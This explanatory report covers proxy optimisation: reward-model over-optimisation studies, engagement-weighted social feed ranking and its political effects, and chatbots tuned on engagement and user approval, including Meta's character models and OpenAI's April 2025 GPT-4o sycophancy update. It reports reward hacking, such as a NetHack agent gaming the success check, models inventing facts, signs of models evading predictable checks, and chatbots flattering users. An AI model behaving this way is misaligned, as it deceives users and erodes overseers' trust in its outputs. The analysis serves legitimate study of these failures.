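The researchers attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation moved the replies away from those on which the reward model had trained. They reasoned that independent, bell-shaped error could not make the gold score fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The main limitation is that the gold model defines what counts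 as good, so the experiment cannot detect cases in which people's ratings differ from what they want.

### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 found

A decline in the gold score now looks less inevitable than it did in 2022. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models built on Qwen and Llama against proxy reward models, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off and hardly fell.

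In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and the gold score peaked at step 370. If a constant discount had been enough to correct the proxy, that share would have stayed roughly constant. The rise was a sign to stop, even though no harm had yet appeared.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a KL penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. Both falls are small, and longer training or larger models might behave differently. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acts like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence from the starting point. It seems to limit the damage by keeping the model near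 that point, without making the reward model harder to exploit.

The changes in the models' behaviour depended on what each reward model overrated. The Qwen-based reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. After training against it, the language models invented facts about non-existent books, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The Llama-based one gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it invented facts much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Neither reward model gave higher scores for going along with a user's wrong suggestion, and the rate at which the language models did so barely changed.

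A team can look for such weaknesses before training. Wang and colleagues collected pairs of replies with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores, and had a language model describe how they differed. Formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources appeared mainly in the replies that the proxy overrated.

The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model with bell-shaped rewards, that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

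σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and the team needs more data. But data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by less than 40%. For best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from at most about ten times as many replies.

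They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. M and √M fitted much worse. Log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments reweighted or selected existing replies and did not train a language model.

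Several other measures reduce over-optimisation without ending it:

- Retraining the reward model between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less over-optimisation with each round, but improvement began to level off after three. Gao and colleagues had predicted that k rounds would add an amount proportional to log k, so that each extra round would help less.
- Using a larger model and a better reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. A rate of 11.9% remained in the best combination, with a model of 32 billion parameters.
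- Checking some replies during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of randomly chosen replies with the gold score and fined overrated ones. Frequent checks with small fines beat rare checks with large ones, even when the expected fine was the same. When a fixed rule decided which replies to check, slightly more of them than expected landed just below its threshold, a first sign that models may learn to evade a predictable check.

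### Conditions under which proxies work

Proxies often work well, and these results help explain why. In the reward-model experiments, the early part of optimisation raised the gold score as well as the proxy. A team has good reason to rely on a proxy when most of the following hold:

- The system stays within the range where someone has checked the proxy against the target. A KL penalty, early stopping or a choice among only a few candidates can keep it there.
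- Extreme errors are rarer than extreme differences in real value.
- The system cannot trade away what the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, a suitable proxy matches true value exactly.
- Someone keeps measuring the target and revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this yields steady gains if each revision rewards whatever people currently care about most, the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and it does not waste resources.
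- It is hard to score well without achieving the target. A program cannot win at Go by looking like a winner, and a false proof should not get past a sound proof checker.

Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion experiment in which researchers restored one of these conditions. They had rewarded a neural network for keeping the plasma in a reactor stable. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a dangerous strain on the machine. The researchers removed its access to those coils and retrained it, and it stabilised the plasma without them.

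A proxy that has worked for years can also fail when a more capable system optimises it. In the computer game NetHack, researchers rewarded agents for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. Earlier methods often failed to get there, while a stronger agent scored a 40% success rate. Recordings of its play showed that it never left the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. The scoring rule counted a success whenever one of them looked like the Oracle.

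## Testing engagement as the goal of a social media feed

A social media feed is a list of posts that software picks and orders for each user. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by how much engagement they expect from that user. Researchers have tested what this proxy promotes, how users feel about the resulting feed, and whether it changes their politics. The evidence about what it promotes is much stronger than the evidence about its effect on politics.

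### How a feed ranks posts

A platform may want its users to be happy, to keep coming back and to look at advertisements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why ranking software doesn't pursue these goals directly. Nobody can trace a user's satisfaction in six months' time back to one post on one afternoon. But the platform learns almost at once whether the user liked the post, replied to it or scrolled past. The ranking therefore works roughly like this:

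1. The software selects a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It puts the highest scores first, after some adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed.

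The third step is the core of the method:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose the software is comparing a useful post about how to renew a passport with a provocative one that insults dog owners.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
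|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Provocative | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The useful post ranks higher with equal weights but scores far lower than the other post with the other weights. The order reverses once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes. More accurate predictions would not change this ranking, just as they would not have helped the health system that predicted cost.

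### Weights that platforms have used

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a score for "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the points from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. If a comment is worth 30 likes, the useful post above would score 0.40 and the provocative one 1.54. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people interacting were. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) gives multipliers of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

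Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly justified the change by citing research suggesting that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. The change was also a response to internal worries that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff settled on the weights in just over a month, according to Metz, using a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries and experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. They used the experiments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting that feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting rather than what they found meaningful. Many people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum weight.

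Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and announced in September 2020 that it would cut it to zero. That year it also reduced the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Narayanan suspects that this again favoured divisive posts, which reliably attract comments, but no public data can confirm it.

In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish the weights its feed algorithm used to rank posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to NYU's CSMaP in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A prediction that the user would report the post had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*.

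In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, released the code of a new ranking system in which a single large model replaced hundreds of hand-built features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A release that August included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists all the weights. The table shows a selection, with a dash where these sources give no figure.

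| Predicted action | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, March 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost or reshare without comment | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply or significant comment | 30 | 27 | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | – | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | – | – | 20 |
| View the post, per second | – | – | 0.004 |
| Mark "not interested" | – | – | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | – | – | −58.8 |
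| Report the post | – | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. A reply had the weight of 30 likes at Facebook, 54 in Twitter's first list and 10 at X in August 2026. Some users divided 234 (for a report) by 0.5 (for a like) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. X also sets the weights partly according to how rare an action is, since a tiny probability needs a large weight to affect the score, so a large weight is weak evidence of how much X values an action.

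The negative weights can change which post ranks higher in the earlier example. With X's weights for likes and replies, the useful post scores 0.10 and the provocative one 0.27. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report the provocative post, its score falls by 0.234 to about 0.04, and the useful post ranks higher. The two posts score equally when the chance of a report is about 0.07%. Whether X's formula favours provocation therefore depends on how often provoked viewers reply and how often they report the post. Researchers can't determine this from the weights alone, so they have to examine the feeds themselves.

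### The assumption that engaging means valuing

A weighted sum of actions is a good guide to what people want only if they engage with what they value. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from their choices.

In 2018 a post by the publisher BuzzFeed about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for the post or arguing with each other about race. Facebook gave a comment of a dozen words 30 points whether it was furious or grateful. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti was not a neutral witness, but that November a Facebook analyst found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more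 negative. The same pattern appeared more widely when the analyst checked 13 other publishers and sites.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the inference can fail even when a platform only wants its users to be happy. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

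In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side gets a value v from each post until it has had enough, and nothing from later posts. After each post, it wants to continue with probability q. The user also gives up W for every post, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive side and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The considered side can end the session only when this does not happen.

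A user therefore wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, each post still leads automatically to another with probability p, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted posts on average. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but raising p makes the user worse off, while raising q makes the user better off as long as v exceeds W.

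| Version of the app | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The second and third versions would score equally well in an A/B test of session length. The last version would have the longest sessions, except that a user who can foresee how the evening will go won't open the app. A platform could therefore see engagement rise with every change until people suddenly quit. Narayanan reports a milder form of this problem at Facebook, where sending more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year.

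The model assumes that what users want on reflection is what they really want, which is a judgement about people rather than a finding. It does not assume that every appeal to impulse is harmful, since a post can be both tempting and worthwhile. It shows that engagement data alone cannot distinguish a better feed from a more compulsive one. That requires other evidence, such as users' answers when asked.

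### Which posts the ranking promotes

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company published the weights of its ranking algorithm. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about each of the roughly 20 tweets in random order.

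The second set of tweets helps control for users' own choice of accounts. Many earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people may simply follow emotional accounts. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although commentators had blamed recommendations. If Twitter's ranked feed is angrier than the latest tweets from the accounts a person follows, the choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation.

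Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than tweets in the chronological feed. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of readers' answers about the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers' own politics may have affected their judgements, but GPT-4's labels showed the same pattern.

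In a later study, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then scored posts from each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds against their answers. X was more likely to boost posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to engage with things they disagree with.

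A ranked feed promotes more than political anger. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in both kinds of feed from several hundred American users in summer 2023.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
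| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest shifts were away from news organisations and towards entertainment. Activists also gained. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained about twice as common.

### How the most active users shape everyone's feed

In the passport example, the weights determined which kind of action counted. They also determine whose actions count, because people who like and reply more often have more influence on a ranking built from likes and replies. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this with American participants.

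In the first study, in May and June 2025, 432 people saw lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from left to right. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each person clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it. About 50% of people on the far left and 47% on the far right said they would, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. People also tended to choose articles from their own side and from higher up the list. Moving an article up one place increased its clicks by about 9%, so it would get about 2.2 times as many clicks at the top as at the bottom.

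In the second experiment, 1,534 people used article lists ranked by earlier participants' choices. Under the neutral rule, each click added one point to an article and everyone saw the same ranking. Under the engagement rule, a like or share added another 100 points, and people on the left, centre and right each had a separate ranking. With these extra points, a click from someone with a 50% chance of liking or sharing adds an average of 51 points, compared with 36 for someone with a 35% chance. The more engaged reader has about 1.4 times the influence on the ranking, much as the 540 town borrowers had more influence on the lender's loss than the 60 rural ones.

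Clicks on the most extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20% among people on the left and on the right, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. In the rankings for right-leaning readers, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 in the neutral rule's shared ranking to 3.2, while centrist articles dropped from 2.4 to 5.5. People in the centre did not significantly change what they clicked on.

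The experiment changed two things at once, the reward for likes and the separate rankings, so it can't show how much either contributed. In the researchers' simulations, each change raised both extremism and polarisation, but the separate rankings generally had the stronger effect. The experiment also had only three runs per topic under each rule, and choosing an article for a small payment isn't much like scrolling through a real feed. It is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is on any platform.

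### How people feel about what they see

After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants in the Twitter study felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They also felt angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and a little sadder (0.09), but happier too (0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested how well its algorithms brought users back. This prediction was the only one of their five main predictions to fail.

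Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked feed (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preference gave opposite results.

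To test whether the algorithm was giving people the kind of tweets they would have picked themselves, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. This stated-preference feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one, so the anger in the ranked feed went beyond what people said they wanted.

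The feed based on users' stated preferences was less partisan than the engagement-based feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. These results suggest that a feed built on what people say they want could shield them from disagreement. However, the pool of tweets was very small, and the engagement algorithm had already selected about half of it, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from.

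Participants reported these reactions to single tweets moments after reading them. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people read tweets more closely when answering questions about 20 in a row than when scrolling past them.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

In the best-known experiment on attitudes, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users of its Facebook and Instagram platforms during the 2020 US election. The change substantially altered the political content that people saw, and they used the platforms less. Yet after up to three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A companion experiment on reshares, which Facebook's 2018 formula had rewarded heavily, found that they amplified political news but did not detectably affect beliefs.

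These results count against any simple claim that ranked feeds polarise people, but they come from switching off the algorithm for people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching it on as well as off, using X. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one.

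| Outcome | Had the chronological feed: stayed | Had the chronological feed: switched to ranked | Had the ranked feed: stayed | Had the ranked feed: switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

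Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching people the other way had no measurable effect, since the difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. A small sample can't explain that result, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

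The last row of the table suggests a reason. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they later switched the algorithm off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. If the same happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment removed the algorithm but not its earlier influence on whom people followed. This also complicates the comparison with accounts that people chose to follow, since a ranked feed may have suggested some of them.

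Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately turned off the default feed differ from everyone else in ways that make them react more strongly to it. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

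Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between parties, which agrees with the results of the experiment on Meta's platforms. The extra dislike people felt after reading single tweets in February 2023 did not show up as lasting hostility after seven weeks of ranked feeds that summer, even among people new to ranked feeds. Both attitudes may be too settled to change in seven weeks. There is evidence that feeds can affect hostility under other conditions. An independent experiment on X changed it by moving hostile political posts up or down, and people who left Facebook for a 2018 study became less polarised.

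### The algorithm and its objective

The effects of switching on a ranking algorithm may not all come from its engagement objective, because the switch also brings in posts from strangers, hides some posts and gives less priority to recent ones. X's current system also adjusts scores after adding them up, as JOPR describes. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, lowers the score of each further post by the same author, and ranks some posts by little-known authors higher. A separate system filters out posts that break rules. In 2023 Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four.

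Any of these could have produced the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found. If subscribers were more conservative than other users, for example, the multiplier would have favoured conservative posts whatever the weights on likes and replies. The platform's owner, Elon Musk, may also have had preferences about what to promote. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which makes his preferences a less complete explanation but doesn't show that engagement was the cause. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, since it favours whoever posted most recently.

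Facebook's 2018 change is hard to interpret for the same reason. It gave more weight to comments and reshares, but it also prioritised posts from close friends. According to an internal memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful, but Hagey and Horwitz judged that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

The clearest evidence about one part of an objective comes from a later change at Facebook. The formula had a term that favoured posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. When staff reduced this term for political and health posts, less false content spread, according to Hagey and Horwitz, who give no figures. Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions",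 the same proxy the change was meant to repair.

The stated-preference feed also comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, because it applied a different score to the same tweets. A full test would randomly assign people to two versions of a live feed that had the same candidates, filters and adjustments and differed only in their weights. One version might count a reply as ten likes and the other as one like. Researchers could then compare the posts, ask people what they thought of them and measure attitudes months later. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest separating the two changes in their own experiment in a similar way, with four groups covering every combination.

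Even that test would miss how the weights might change what people post. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the 2018 change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook. Nieman Lab, which reported that angry reactions dominated many Facebook pages about 14 months after the change, cautioned that such content might have increased anyway. But if the parties were right, everyone in Poland saw more negative posts, including users whose own feed ranking had not changed. An experiment comparing two groups of Polish users would not detect this increase, because it would affect both groups.

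## Testing engagement and approval as the goal of a chatbot

A social media feed can only choose among posts that people have written. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training can change every sentence a user reads. Users' reactions can enter its development at three points:

- As a training reward. The developer scores replies by the reaction they get or would probably get, and training makes high-scoring replies more common.
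- As a filter on training data. The developer generates several replies to a prompt, keeps the one that users would probably like best, and trains the model to imitate it.
- As the result that decides a release. The developer tries a new version on some users in an A/B test, and releases it if they prefer its replies or come back more often.

The last of these can shape a chatbot even if the company never uses people's reactions in training. Suppose a company builds ten versions that differ in how much they flatter people, and releases the one with the most return visits. If flattery brings users back, the released version will probably be one of the more flattering ones. If the company builds the next ten from that version, the chatbot can become more flattering with each update.

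Meta used the second and third methods for its AI characters, and OpenAI used the first and third for ChatGPT.

### How Meta trained its AI characters

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the development of the models behind the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Their stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement:

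breadth = average, over all users, of the share of days on which a user engages

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engage at all

Total engagement could be the number of messages sent. Depth, the number of messages per active user, can be misleading on its own because it leaves out everyone who stays away. Suppose 100 people have the old version. In one week, 30 of them send 30 messages each, 20 send 5 each, and the rest send none. Depth is 1,000/50, or 20. A new version then drives away the 20 light users and changes nothing for the others. Depth rises to 900/30, or 30, although total messages fall from 1,000 to 900. Breadth would also fall, because 30 people use the chatbot instead of 50, so depth and breadth have to be read together.

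Neither metric gives a score to a single reply, which is what training needs. Each round of development therefore used stand-ins:

1. The team collected conversations from users and internal testers, filtered them for privacy and safety, and capped any one character's share at 3%.
2. Annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one.
3. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these choices. It also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.
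4. For each prompt, a chat model generated several replies. The team kept the best-scoring one if it passed a threshold, and trained the new model to imitate the replies it had kept.
5. Reinforcement learning then raised the score from the annotators' reward model.
6. A seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The team used predicted reactions in the fourth step, as an extra score for ranking replies, but decided against using them as a reward in the fifth. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained to earn one could learn to flatter. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than any clarifying questions, which made the predictor favour long answers over questions. Some activities also attract more positive ratings than others, so the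 predictor could become more accurate by recognising an activity, such as romantic role-play, without judging the reply. Using the predictions only for ranking doesn't remove these biases, but it limits their effect, because ranking can only select from a few replies that a model has already produced.

### Fifteen versions and one failure

Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards. The table shows how each of those eight changed engagement relative to the version before it. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testing.

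| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

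The largest gain in breadth (8.8%) and the largest gain in depth (19.4%) came from different versions. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised both metrics, but their table shows only six. Four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both by more than chance would easily explain. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as version 10's ability to send images without being asked.

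Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). On internal traffic, the reward model gave it a win rate of only 43.7% against the previous version. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Gao and colleagues had produced this over-optimisation in the laboratory, and here it occurred in a product with millions of users.

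The team then set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues say the later versions followed this rule, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also done well at 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release. However, any threshold is a guess when there has been only one failure.

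Something other than the reward may also cause a behaviour to increase during training. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot's tendency to imitate the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

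The same project also showed learning bias in its original sense, because the model often answered Hindi speakers in English. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct this and added Hindi examples to the training data. On a test set built from hard cases, failures to match the user's language fell from 75% to 1.5%. In the broader figures for version 15, the model still matched the user's language only 86% of the time for Hindi, compared with 98% for Spanish.

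### Safety checks without a measure of wellbeing

Meta's safety measures begin when someone creates a character. Automated classifiers check it against a set of rules, and the system rejects any character that fails a required one. People review uncertain cases and characters that users report. During chats, the system blocks prompts and replies that it classifies as unsafe, and it applies similar filters to conversations before they enter the training data. A new model must also pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Nie and colleagues do not report how often unsafe replies got through.

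The paper names wellbeing among the purposes of the characters but reports no measure of it. The closest figures describe the characters' replies. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, but it would rise whether the characters had become kinder or more flattering. The A/B tests detected the failure of version 12 because it reduced engagement, so they would have missed a version that raised engagement but left people worse off.

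The available evidence gives little reason to assume that engagement is a good sign of wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time and adjusted for their initial wellbeing. People who began with more intensive use, more use for companionship or more self-disclosure tended to continue, and this sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing later. The estimated effects were very small (−0.02 to −0.03), and the study did not assign people to use the chatbots more or less, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to them more. Meta's A/B tests did assign people at random, so a survey of both groups some weeks later would have given much better evidence.

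### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with rewards for several qualities, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, to all users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

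The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory and used newer training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

Adding a reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose, for example, that each reply gets two scores, which the developer combines in a weighted average.

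| Reply | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total at 90% primary, 10% thumbs | Total at 60% primary, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The primary reward is higher for honest criticism than for flattery in both cases, but flattery gets the higher total once the thumbs score has more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off or were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed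 the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also said user feedback was often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The episode is therefore evidence against giving user approval too much weight, but not against collecting user feedback.

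### What The New York Times added

OpenAI says it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests, but it doesn't say which patterns counted in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by that month, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees said that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures.

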